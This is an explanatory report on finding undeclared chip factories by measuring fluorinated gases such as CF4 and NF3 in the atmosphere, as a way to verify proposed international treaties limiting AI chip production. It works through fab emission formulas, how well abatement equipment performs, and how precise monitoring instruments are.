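# Detecting undeclared chip factories from fluorinated gases in the atmosphere

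## The gases a chip factory releases, and why a treaty inspector might look for them

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Fabs use fluorinated gases to etch patterns into the wafers and to clean the machines that coat them. The main ones are carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) and nitrogen trifluoride (NF3), but fabs also use hexafluoroethane (C2F6) and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). Some of the gas breaks down in use, and equipment on the exhaust line can destroy much of the rest, but a little escapes and stays in the air for centuries. All four gases warm the climate, so atmospheric chemists track them. Chemists used the same kind of measurement to trace unreported emissions of CFC-11, a banned foam-blowing gas, to eastern China.

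Air monitoring might also help to enforce an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would stop or slow the development of the most advanced AI systems, mostly by controlling the chips those systems run on. An undeclared fab, which a party to the treaty has not reported to the other parties or to inspectors, would make chips that are not subject to these controls. If other countries could detect its gases far downwind, they could look for it from outside the border without needing permission.

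### Why an AI treaty would cover chip production

Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Algorithms and data fit on a disk, so treaty proposals focus heavily on hardware.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

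Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared data centre, and any plant they could not track would have to stop production. A council led by the United States and China could also cap the world's yearly output. The cap would guard against what arms-control specialists call breakout, in which a country stockpiles chips, quits the treaty and builds superintelligence before the others can react. As of December 2026, no international agreement limiting AI chip production is in force.

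A secret fab would defeat this scheme because the tracking starts with chips that inspectors see being made. Even a small output could be enough to matter. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, a thousand would take about twelve days. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly sixty chips of that size, so a thousand chips might need a few dozen wafers, allowing for defects. The operator would also have to obtain memory and packaging. Large commercial fabs start tens of thousands of wafers a month. The gas a fab uses rises roughly with the number of wafers it processes, so a small secret fab would be much harder to detect by monitoring the air.

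Inspectors who concentrate on declared sites can miss undeclared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that this happened repeatedly under the older inspection system for nuclear non-proliferation. Every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb, but Iraq got close, and governments strengthened the system afterwards.

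### How the existing proposals would find a hidden fab

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Two include caps on chip production, and three include inspections of fabs. According to the paper, the proposals focus on monitoring facilities that inspectors already know about. They give less attention to controlling the supply of new chips or finding hidden sites, and their ideas for finding hidden fabs are brief.

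One approach is to track what a chip factory has to buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists controls on EUV machines and silicon wafers, alongside surveillance for new factory construction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would track everything from raw materials to clean-room components, though they doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) add customs records, but note that a country could evade these by making chips locally.

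Chipmaking equipment is also easier to get than the EUV monopoly suggests. According to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, the bigger concern is China's easy access to older lithography machines, which can still produce advanced AI chips. Reuters reported a Chinese EUV prototype in December 2025, but it would reach commercial use in 2030 at the earliest. A covert fab might well rely on the older machines, which need repeated rounds of patterning and etching to print fine features. It would therefore probably use more etching gas per chip than a modern fab.

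Another option, suggested by Wasil and colleagues, is to use satellites to look for the visual and thermal signatures of chip plants, but a fab resembles other industrial plants. Koopmanschap and Barten group fabs with smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as customers that draw a steady electrical load around the clock. This makes them hard to distinguish from data centres by their electricity use, and presumably from one another. Inspectors inside a building could quickly confirm whether it is a fab, but they would first need to know which building to inspect. Once inside, they could count lithography machines and measure floor space to estimate the plant's maximum output.

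The remaining source of evidence is people. Scher and Thiergart think that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and that international rules combined with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They say this only in a short table note, and have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates. But the reasoning, though limited, is sound, because a fab needs builders, equipment engineers and suppliers as well as operators, and any of them might talk. Scher also puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of ways to uncover covert AI projects.

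Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are less sure in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rating the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. They also point out that some of the most useful practices, such as regular employee interviews, require the cooperation of the inspected state. Inspectors would have nobody to interview at a site that the state has not declared.

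Air sampling is not among the detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the eight proposals, or among Wasil and colleagues' ten methods, Scher's 28 mechanisms, or Scher and Thiergart's table of ways to locate AI hardware. That table does mention "other sources of information" that intelligence agencies might use to find unregistered fabs, a phrase broad enough to include air sampling.

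The omission is defensible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for some years. They argue that as AI needs less computing power, smaller and cruder fabs will become useful to a violator, but that a hidden data centre will still be harder to find than a hidden fab. If they are right, air monitoring would strengthen a part of the system that is not the weakest. Scher and Thiergart suggest this could change, because highly capable AI might open up new routes to making chips. The case for air monitoring is therefore as a second line of defence that does not depend on the loyalty of a fab's staff or the consent of its government.

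Arms control already uses the air in this way. Baker describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear tests, partly by sampling the air for particles from them. Analysts then work out where a signal came from. A closer parallel is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant cuts up and dissolves spent nuclear fuel to extract plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials assessed it as a tracer of covert plutonium separation, and Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*, modelled how it would travel through the atmosphere. Krypton-85 is harder to hide than a fab's fluorinated gases because no chemical treatment can destroy it. A reprocessing plant must trap it or release it, whereas a fab can burn or break apart its fluorinated gases before they leave the building.

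### What the gases do and how long they last

Etching removes material from the wafer wherever a protective mask leaves it exposed. An operator feeds a fluorinated gas into a vacuum chamber and applies a strong electric field, which turns the gas into a plasma, a mixture of electrons, ions and broken molecules. The broken molecules release fluorine atoms. These combine with silicon to form silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps draw off. When the exposed material is silicon dioxide, the carbon in CF4 or C2F6 helps by carrying away the oxygen.

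The same chemistry is used to clean the machines. Equipment that deposits thin films on wafers also coats its own walls, and flakes of that coating ruin chips. Between batches, fluorine from an NF3 plasma removes the coating. Sung-Woo Park, a researcher at the South Korean gas company SK Specialty, explained in AIP's *Combating Climate Change with Better Semiconductor Manufacturing* that an ideal process would decompose all the NF3, and that even a small escaping portion could matter for the climate. An air monitor would have to detect the portion of NF3 and the other gases that escapes.

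| Gas | Main use in a fab | Approximate atmospheric lifetime | Approximate level in clean air, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | Etching silicon dioxide and other films | 50,000 years | 86 ppt |
| NF3 | Cleaning deposition chambers | 570 years | 2 ppt |
| C2F6 | Etching; chamber cleaning in older processes | 10,000 years | 5 ppt |
| SF6 | Etching silicon, especially deep features | 1,000 years (older estimates: 3,200) | 10 ppt |

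The unit in the last column, ppt, stands for parts per trillion: one molecule of the gas in a trillion molecules of air.

The lifetimes are long because the molecules are stable. Rain does not wash them out, and the reactions that clear most pollutants from the lower atmosphere barely affect them. They break down only high in the atmosphere, under hard ultraviolet light or in collisions with energetic particles. An inspector can therefore neglect decay. In a week of travel from fab to monitoring station, NF3 loses about 0.003 per cent of its mass, so any fall in concentration along the way is due to dilution, which a weather model can estimate. A lifetime of a decade would serve nearly as well. Krypton-85, for example, has a half-life of 10.8 years and loses about 0.1 per cent in a week.

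The stability of CF4 also makes new releases harder to detect. Almost all the CF4 that industry has ever released is still in the air, and a new release has to stand out against it.

### What a monitoring station can tell

The background level of a gas is its level in well-mixed air far from any source, and it changes slowly. When the wind brings air from a factory or an industrial region, the reading rises above the background for hours or days. The excess is called the enhancement. If the background of CF4 is 86.0 ppt and a sample contains 86.5 ppt, the enhancement is 0.5 ppt.

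The background gives a good estimate of the whole world's emissions. One ppt of CF4, spread through the entire atmosphere, weighs about 15,600 tonnes, so a rise of one ppt in a year means that the world released roughly that much. But the background can't reveal a single plant, because a hypothetical fab releasing ten tonnes of CF4 a year would raise it by less than a thousandth of a ppt. Detection therefore depends on measuring the enhancement in air that passed over the site recently enough to be only partly diluted.

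Emissions can be estimated top-down, from measurements of the air, or bottom-up, from industry data on how much gas the factories bought and what fraction should survive the process and the exhaust treatment. Bottom-up estimates depend on honest and complete reporting, so they would miss a hidden fab, though its emissions would still contribute to the top-down estimate.

Measured emissions can differ widely from declared ones. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reported on a study by Ben Adam of the University of Bristol and colleagues, which put emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, far above what countries declare. The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reached similar figures. Air measurements can therefore contradict official reports convincingly enough for a treaty body to take notice, although a discrepancy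 in total emissions does not identify the plant responsible.

Several networks already make such measurements. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international collaboration whose records go back to 1978, runs automated instruments at coastal and mountain stations that measure all four fab gases. One of its stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju, often receives air from eastern China. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects air in flasks at remote sites around the world and analyses it in Boulder, Colorado. The China Meteorological Administration has its own stations, including Shangdianzi, north-east of Beijing. Scientists set up these networks to study climate and the ozone layer, and did not choose the station sites to detect hidden fabs.

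### Five premises

Air monitoring could expose an undeclared fab only if all of the following hold.

1. The fab releases enough gas. A small covert plant would use less than a commercial one, and an operator who feared detection could spend far more on exhaust treatment than climate rules demand.

2. The gas reaches a station above the noise. The wind has to blow the right way, and the enhancement has to exceed both the error of the instrument and the ordinary wobble of the background.

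3. Analysts can locate the source. They do this by running weather models backwards from the station, and the answer comes out as a region on a map. Inspectors need something closer to an address.

4. Analysts can tell the fab apart from everything else that emits the same gases. Declared fabs are the obvious problem, but aluminium smelters release CF4 and C2F6, electrical switchgear leaks SF6, and factories that make display panels use NF3.

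5. Somebody can act on the finding. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections, which a party can demand at short notice. They modelled these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have no right to refuse such an inspection. According to Scher, no member has ever used the power.

How strictly these tests should apply depends on how the air data will be used. If a measurement were the only evidence for sending inspectors into a rival's territory, it would have to identify a site and rule out innocent explanations. It could be much vaguer if it served only as a tip. Nuclear inspectors already work from tips. Baker describes how they combine information from national intelligence agencies with their own limited data to pick out a suspect site, and only then investigate it. Similarly, an unexplained plume of NF3 from one province would be a reason to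 examine that province with satellites.

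## How much gas one fab releases after abatement

Judging by one American plant's report for 2024, a fab that makes about 26,000 wafers a month releases roughly nine tonnes of CF4 a year and less than half a tonne of NF3, C2F6 and SF6 combined. Without exhaust treatment it would release nearer 25 tonnes of CF4, and with excellent treatment it might release a few hundred kilograms. A hidden fab's CF4 emissions could fall anywhere in that range, and would depend more on the quality of its exhaust treatment than on its size.

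### From gas bought to gas released

Fabs usually calculate their emissions from the amount of gas they use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes how large American fabs must do this, and the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces the rule in *Calculating GHG emissions* (2024). For each gas and each type of process, the calculation is:

E = C × (1 − U) × (1 − a × d × t)

- E is the amount of the gas released in a year.
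- C is the amount the fab feeds into the process, which it works out from purchases and changes in stock.
- U is the fraction that the plasma breaks up, so 1 − U is the fraction that leaves the chamber intact.
- a is the fraction of the gas that goes to tools fitted with abatement equipment.
- d is the destruction and removal efficiency, the fraction of the gas entering the abatement equipment that the equipment destroys or captures.
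- t is the uptime, the fraction of the tools' running time during which the abatement equipment is working.

Suppose a fab feeds 1,000 kg of CF4 into its etching tools. By EPA's default factor, 65 per cent passes through the plasma intact, which leaves 650 kg. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the gas goes to tools with abatement, and that the abatement equipment destroys 87 per cent of the CF4 that reaches it while running and runs 97 per cent of the time. Then a × d × t is 0.76, and the fab releases about 156 kg. Raising the destruction efficiency to 99 per cent would only cut this to 88 kg, because most of the remaining gas comes from tools without abatement and from downtime.

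Fragments in the plasma also recombine into new gases. The fab calculates these by-products with a second formula:

P = C × B × (1 − a × d × t)

Here P is the amount of by-product released, and B is the kilograms of by-product formed per kilogram of gas fed in. The terms a, d and t now describe how the abatement equipment handles the by-product.

A fab that has not measured its own factors can use EPA's defaults. The values below are for 300-millimetre wafers and come from *Table I-4 to Subpart I of Part 98* in eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. The destruction efficiencies come from J. J. Keller's *Table I-16 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024).

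| Gas and use | Fraction leaving the chamber intact | CF4 formed per kg of gas used | Default destruction efficiency for the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4, etching | 0.65 | – | 87% |
| C2F6, etching | 0.80 | 0.21 kg | 98% |
| SF6, etching | 0.30 | 0.033 kg | 95% |
| NF3, etching | 0.16 | 0.044 kg | 96% |
| NF3, cleaning with plasma made inside the chamber | 0.20 | 0.037 kg | 96% |
| NF3, cleaning with remote plasma | 0.018 | 0.037 kg | 96% |

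In remote plasma cleaning, a separate unit breaks up NF3 and pipes the fluorine into the chamber. Only 18 grams of each kilogram of NF3 remain intact, but the process also produces 37 grams of CF4. A fab that cleans its chambers this way therefore emits about twice as much CF4 as NF3 by mass, even before abatement.

### Why so much of the exhaust is CF4

NF3 contains no carbon, so the carbon in the CF4 must come from elsewhere. One source is the coating on the chamber walls. Many of the films that fabs deposit contain carbon, which reacts with the fluorine to form CF4. The US rule lets a fab count this by-product as zero if it uses NF3 only in chambers that never handle carbon-containing films. A maker of advanced chips would struggle to meet that condition, because the insulating layers between the wires usually contain carbon.

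Many abatement units burn natural gas, and fluorine from chamber cleaning can react with the fuel to make CF4. By the default factors, every kilogram of NF3 used in remote cleaning yields half a kilogram of fluorine gas. EPA's default is 0.116 kg of CF4 per kilogram of fluorine, or 58 grams per kilogram of NF3, which is more than the chamber produces. Fabs need to count this CF4 only for equipment bought and installed since the start of 2025, and can leave it out if somebody certifies that the unit converts less than 0.1 per cent of the fluorine. Reports for earlier years do not include it.

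CF4 is also the hardest of the four gases to destroy. *Optimization of Sol–Gel Catalysts with Zirconium and Tungsten Additives*, a study of catalysts for destroying it, gives the energy of its carbon–fluorine bond as 543 kilojoules per mole. Its four bonds are identical, so there is no weaker one to break first. C2F6 also has a carbon–carbon bond, which breaks more easily. Burning CF4 therefore takes a hotter flame. With a catalyst, CF4 can react with steam at a lower temperature, forming carbon dioxide and hydrogen fluoride.

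### A worked example: Fab 8

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, runs Fab 8 in Malta, New York. The company told EPA that the fab processed 22,234 square metres of silicon in 2024. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 0.0707 square metres, so this comes to about 315,000 wafers a year, or 26,000 a month. The last three columns of the table below are estimates, which the following paragraphs explain.

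| Gas | Reported release, 2024 (tonnes) | Release per wafer (grams) | No abatement (tonnes) | 90% destroyed (tonnes) | 99% destroyed (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 9.09 | 28.9 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| NF3 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| C2F6 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| SF6 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| All four | 9.5 | 30 | 33 | 3.3 | 0.33 |

GlobalFoundries reported an effective fab-wide destruction efficiency of 0.71. Dividing the 9.5 tonnes by the remaining 0.29 gives 33 tonnes without abatement. This total is reasonable, but the same division gives wrong amounts for the individual gases. The 0.71 is an average weighted by each gas's effect on the climate, and a tonne of NF3 counts more than twice as much as a tonne of CF4. More importantly, the fab's abatement differs greatly from one process to another.

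Of the 9.09 tonnes of CF4, 6.4 came from remote plasma cleaning and 2.7 from etching. GlobalFoundries claimed destruction only for the etching emissions, so only the 2.7 tonnes need scaling up to estimate what the fab would release without treatment.

The default factors can be used to estimate how much gas the fab used. If each kilogram of NF3 yields 0.037 kg of CF4, then 6.4 tonnes of CF4 imply about 173 tonnes of NF3, or 550 grams per wafer. About 3.1 tonnes of that NF3 would have left the chambers intact. GlobalFoundries reported releasing 0.17 tonnes of NF3 from this process, so abatement must have removed 94 per cent. With a default efficiency of 96 per cent, that requires abatement on about 98 per cent of the gas flow, after allowing for downtime. Applying the same coverage to etching, where the default efficiency for CF4 is 87 per cent, gives 18.6 tonnes of CF4 before treatment. Adding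 the 6.4 tonnes from cleaning brings the total to 25 tonnes. The four gases estimated this way also add up to 33 tonnes, by coincidence.

GlobalFoundries calculated these figures using default factors for every fluorinated process gas in the report, although the rule allows a fab to test its stacks. The true release of CF4 could therefore be well below or well above nine tonnes. The company took no credit for CF4 destroyed by the units that treat the cleaning exhaust. If those units destroy it at the default rate, the total falls to about 3.6 tonnes. But Fab 8 has abatement units that burn natural gas, which can make CF4 from fluorine. If all the units on its cleaning tools burn gas and make CF4 at the default rate, they add nearly ten tonnes and the total rises to about 19.

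Some evidence suggests that the defaults are too high. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of F-GHGs Emission Estimates*, measured emissions from South Korean chipmaking processes with advanced abatement and concluded that the older international default factors used in Korea overstate them. EPA's 2008 tests at an IBM fab also suggest that the defaults are too high. Three etching processes there sent about 0.06 to 0.7 grams of CF4 per wafer to the abatement equipment. In the reconstruction for Fab 8, etching produces 59 grams per wafer, which would take about 80 steps at the highest of those rates and many more at the lower ones. An advanced process has on the order of a hundred etching steps, but not all of them use CF4.

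EPA decides which fabs have to report by using fixed emission factors per square metre of silicon, listed in J. J. Keller's *Table I-1 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2024). These cruder factors would give Fab 8 about 20 tonnes of CF4, close to the 25 estimated here. They would also give it 22 tonnes of C2F6, ten times the estimate, probably because they date from 2010, when more fabs still cleaned their chambers with carbon-based gases. A covert fab built from old equipment might also clean with those gases, and would then release a good deal of C2F6.

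### Other declared fabs

Comparisons with other fabs are rough because most public figures combine all the gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Intel's site in Chandler, Arizona, which makes leading-edge processors, released 378,990 tonnes by this measure in 2023, according to EPA data. Fab 8's figure for 2024 was 141,849 tonnes. Both figures include emissions from fuel burned on site. If Chandler's mix of gases resembled Fab 8's, it would have released about 24 tonnes of CF4. Chandler has several fabs and the data don't include its wafer output, so we can't tell from this comparison whether leading-edge logic produces more gas per wafer.

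Memory fabs probably release more gas than processor fabs. *Direct Emissions in Semiconductor Manufacturing Are Increasing Again* (2026), a study of company reports by the European think tank Interface, shows that direct emissions from SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, rose from 2.3 million to 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2023 and 2024. Interface suspects that demand for AI memory is part of the reason, since making it requires etching very deep, narrow holes and cleaning the chambers often. But high-bandwidth memory was only about 5 per cent of the market for working memory in 2024, so ordinary memory must account for much of the rise. If a violator also had to make high-bandwidth memory in secret, the memory fab might be easier to detect than the processor fab.

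Company totals can also be hard to compare from year to year. Samsung, for example, first included NF3 in its direct emissions in 2024, which may explain part of that year's increase. The totals do show that the industry can cut emissions quickly, as they fell by 30 per cent across 29 manufacturers between 2021 and 2023. Interface notes that short-term reductions usually come from abatement equipment, though the memory market was also in a slump for part of that period.

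### How well abatement works

Most abatement equipment sits close to the tool it serves, just after the vacuum pump. A combustion unit burns the exhaust in a natural gas flame at 1,200 to 1,500 °C. A plasma unit passes it through an electric arc at 10,000 °C or more. A water scrubber then washes out the hydrogen fluoride and other soluble products. Some plants instead use catalysts, which work at around 700 °C.

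EPA's *Developing a Reliable Fluorinated Greenhouse Gas (F-GHG) Destruction or Removal Efficiency (DRE)* (2008) describes 2007 tests of two abatement units at a working NEC fab in California. One unit destroyed more than 99.9 per cent of the NF3 fed to it, and the testers still found none in its exhaust after they turned the gas down and let the temperature fall from 820 to 480 °C. The other, which was in normal service treating C2F6 and CF4 from chamber cleaning, destroyed no measurable amount of either. An operator who installs abatement equipment and never tests it could be releasing nearly all of its CF4.

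Tests at IBM's 300-millimetre fab in New York the following year found better performance. Two gas-fired units destroyed more than 98 per cent of every gas except CF4. They destroyed 83 to 90 per cent of the CF4 during wafer processing, according to EPA's *Developing a Reliable Fluorinated Greenhouse Gas (F-GHG) Destruction or Removal Efficiency (DRE)* (2009). When the testers ran the gas without processing wafers, one of the units destroyed 79 per cent of the CF4 from one chamber and 88 per cent from another.

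Equipment has improved since then. EPA raised its default efficiency for CF4 from 75 per cent, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Table I–16 to Subpart I of Part 98* (2014), to 87 per cent in 2024. Makers of the newest units advertise 95 per cent or more. *A Study on the Development of Destruction or Removal Efficiency (DRE)* (2024) reports the largest set of field tests, which covered 1,794 units at 15 companies in South Korea between 2018 and 2023. Plasma units did better than combustion units. *Study on the Destruction and Removal Efficiency (DRE) of Perfluorinated Compound Gases* (Kang, Woo and colleagues, 2024) also used measurements from Korean companies, and found that the efficiency for CF4 was more uncertain than for other gases and depended on the type of unit.

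Such tests reveal little about downtime. The Korean researchers measured each unit for an hour of normal operation, which gives d in the formula but not t. They also report that plasma units typically run for three to four months between failures because their electrodes wear out, while combustion units run for six to twelve months. Fab 8 has 182 units treating CF4 from its etching tools. If all of them were plasma units, one or two would fail on an average day.

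These failures matter less than one might expect from their number. If the tool kept running during repairs, the fab would lose about 0.3 per cent of its abatement time with eight-hour repairs, or about 1 per cent with repairs that took a full day. A 1 per cent loss is negligible for a fab that destroys 87 per cent of its CF4, but it would roughly double the release from one that destroys 99 per cent.

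### The range for an undeclared fab

An undeclared fab's emissions can be estimated by scaling Fab 8's to different outputs. The table shows tonnes of CF4 a year.

| Abatement | 5,000 wafers a month | 26,000 wafers a month | 50,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 25 | 48 |
| As reported by Fab 8 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 17 |
| 90% of CF4 destroyed | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 99% of CF4 destroyed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

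The estimates assume that the covert fab uses as much gas per wafer as Fab 8, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A fab with older lithography machines would need more etching steps and therefore more gas, and a memory fab would probably use even more. At Fab 8's reported rate, a fab making 5,000 to 50,000 wafers a month would release 65 to 650 kg of NF3 a year, which is less than its CF4 emissions at any size in that range.

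A violator might need fewer than 5,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about sixty large AI chips, so a line making 500 wafers a month could produce up to 30,000 chips a month before allowing for defects. The line would release about 170 kg of CF4 a year with Fab 8's abatement, or about 5 kg if it destroyed 99 per cent of the CF4.

### Could a state destroy almost all of it?

A state hiding a fab could go well beyond commercial practice. It could fit abatement to every tool and choose units that don't burn natural gas and so make no extra CF4. It could also install interlocks, which shut off the process gas whenever the abatement equipment stops. American fabs already use these, and EPA lets a fab whose tools are all interlocked count its abatement uptime as 100 per cent. NF3 would be the easiest gas to remove. At the 99.9 per cent removal measured in California, a fab processing 50,000 wafers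 a month would release about 12 kg of it a year.

CF4 would be harder to remove. Two units in series, each destroying 90 per cent of the CF4 that enters it, would in principle destroy 99 per cent, but the second might do worse because it would receive much more dilute gas. The Korean study cites an experiment by Ko and colleagues (2014) in which a plasma unit destroyed a smaller share of the CF4 when the incoming concentration was lower. The exhaust is already dilute because the vacuum pumps add large amounts of nitrogen. At the IBM fab, CF4 averaged about 380 parts per million of the gas entering the abatement unit. Trapping the CF4 instead of destroying it would mean filtering all that nitrogen as well.

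The operator could also try to avoid the gases altogether. Fluorine can replace NF3 for cleaning chambers, though it would still form CF4 from carbon-containing films. Etching gases are harder to replace. Interface expects that finding alternatives for the full range of them could take another decade or longer, and existing fabs could not easily adopt these alternatives because they would have to change their processes.

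Defenders of air monitoring can reply that no factory runs perfectly. Abatement units fail, and many have a bypass valve that sends exhaust around them so that a fault doesn't ruin the wafers in the tool. Gas can also leak from pipes and fittings before it reaches the tool, so abatement doesn't treat it. Interlocks prevent releases during failures only by stopping production, so an operator under pressure to deliver chips may be tempted to switch them off.

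Fabs also pump fluorinated liquids around their tools to control the temperature, and some of the liquid evaporates or leaks without passing through the abatement equipment. Fab 8 lost about 4.7 tonnes in 2024, including 2.1 tonnes of perfluorotripropylamine. That is half as much by weight as its CF4 emissions. Monitoring stations could in principle look for such compounds too, but a covert operator could use a different coolant or seal the system better.

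A fab's emissions will not be zero, but they may still be too small to detect. A determined and competent state could probably destroy 95 to 99 per cent of its CF4 over a year. A fab of 50,000 wafers a month would then release 0.5 to 2.4 tonnes a year, and one of 5,000 wafers a month 50 to 240 kg. The objection that abatement could hide a fab is therefore strong for small fabs and weaker for large ones. Buying the abatement equipment would also leave a trail. Fab 8's units come from Edwards, Centrotherm and GST, and an order for a couple of hundred from any such supplier would be hard to explain without a fab, though Chinese firms also make them.

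Annual totals can also hide short releases. A monitoring station's reading depends on how fast gas was escaping when the air passed over the fab. If a fab of Fab 8's size lost all its abatement for a week and kept running, it would release about half a tonne of CF4 in that week, twice as much as in a whole year at 99 per cent destruction. This could happen if an interruption to the natural gas supply put out the burners and the operator had disabled the interlocks. A single faulty abatement unit would not cause it, since each unit serves only a few tools.

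## The smallest release a monitoring station can detect

In ordinary daytime weather, a good monitoring station 100 km downwind of Fab 8 could detect the fab's CF4, at about twice the detection limit, but not its NF3, C2F6 or SF6. If the fab destroyed 99 per cent of its CF4, the station would have to be within about 5 km to detect the rest in a single reading. These distances come from a simple dilution calculation that assumes instrument error is the only source of noise.

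### How the Medusa works

Most of the measurements come from the Medusa, an instrument that the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the University of Bristol developed. AGAGE runs one at each of its main stations. The Medusa concentrates the trace gases from two litres of air, separates them and measures the amount of each (University of Bristol, *Medusa system*).

The air first goes through driers and into a trap, a small tube of absorbent beads at about −165 °C. The trace gases stick to the beads, while most of the nitrogen and oxygen passes through. Collecting two litres of air takes about 20 minutes. Helium then flushes out the leftover nitrogen, oxygen, argon and methane.

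CF4 comes off the beads more easily than most of the other gases, so the instrument processes it first. It warms the trap enough to release the CF4, catches it on a second, smaller trap and flushes that one too. Then it heats the second trap to drive the CF4 through a packed tube, or column. In this method, called gas chromatography, different gases take different times to pass through the column, so the CF4 reaches the detector separately from any remaining krypton and carbon dioxide. Afterwards the instrument sends the other gases through a longer column, which it heats gradually from 40 to 200 °C so that they emerge one after another.

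The detector is a mass spectrometer, which breaks the molecules into electrically charged fragments and counts those of a chosen mass. For NF3, it counts molecules that have lost one fluorine atom. The count rises and falls as the gas emerges from the column, and the size of this peak shows how much gas was in the sample. To convert the peak into a concentration and correct for drift in the detector, the instrument also measures air of known composition from a tank before and after the sample.

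Each analysis takes about an hour. The Medusa alternates between air samples and tank measurements, so it measures 12 air samples a day. The instrument at Gosan measures one air sample every 130 minutes (Arnold, Manning and colleagues, 2018, *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*). At the Taunus Observatory near Frankfurt, operators run two air samples between tank measurements, which gives about 16 air samples a day (Engel and Meixner, 2026, *Climate Neutrality by 2050*).

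At all these rates, the instrument draws in air for less than a quarter of the time, so a narrow plume that crosses the station in half an hour could pass between two samples. Flasks are much worse for catching such plumes. Prinn (2018), in *History of environmentally important atmospheric gases*, notes that weekly flask programmes miss these short pollution events, and their designers usually try to avoid local pollution anyway.

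### Why NF3 is hard to measure

NF3 boils at −129 °C, so the trap has to be extremely cold to hold it. At that temperature, the trap also holds some krypton and carbon dioxide, which are far more abundant. Air contains roughly a quarter of a million krypton atoms for every molecule of NF3, so even a small residue can interfere with the measurement.

CF4 is nearly as volatile as NF3, but the air contains over twenty times as much of it. Arnold, Harth and colleagues report in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Global Emissions and Emission Factors Estimated from Atmospheric Observations* that the mass spectrometer also responds weakly to NF3, and that many of the usual column materials distort the measurement so that the peak is no longer proportional to the amount of gas. Chemists first detected NF3 in the atmosphere in 2008, but their method took too much instrument and staff time for routine monitoring.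 A redesigned Medusa with a different column solved the problem, and Gosan has measured NF3 since November 2013.

A Chinese instrument now offers an alternative to the Medusa. *Concentration changes of atmospheric F-gases and analysis of their potential sources* (Nan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports using it to measure CF4, NF3 and nine other fluorinated gases in canisters of Antarctic air. Its readings agree with the Medusa's to within 2 per cent, but for gases at the concentration of CF4, its repeated measurements scatter by 0.5 to 1 per cent, several times as much as the Medusa's. With that much scatter, a single sample taken 100 km from Fab 8 would not be enough to detect it.

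### Background levels and instrument precision

The table shows the background concentration of each gas, how fast that concentration is growing and how precisely the Medusa measures it. Precision here means the standard deviation of repeated measurements of the same air.

| Gas | Background in 2025 (ppt) | Growth (ppt a year) | Precision (per cent) | Precision (ppt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | about 92 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
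| NF3 | 4.2 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| C2F6 | about 5.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| SF6 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The SF6 level is the global average for November 2025 from NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Sulfur Hexafluoride (SF6)*. The NF3 level and precision are Engel and Meixner's figures for the Taunus Observatory. The CF4 and C2F6 levels are extrapolated from Prinn's 2016 figures of 82.7 and 4.56 ppt, and could be off by a few tenths of a ppt or more. These errors hardly matter for detection, because a station compares each reading with its own recent background.

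Prinn's precision figures are typical values for the network, and some instruments are more precise. Western, Rigby and colleagues give 0.1 per cent for CF4 in *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases* (2025). The Taunus instrument usually achieves 0.3 per cent for SF6, but its NF3 precision can worsen to 2.5 per cent when the laboratory temperature fluctuates.

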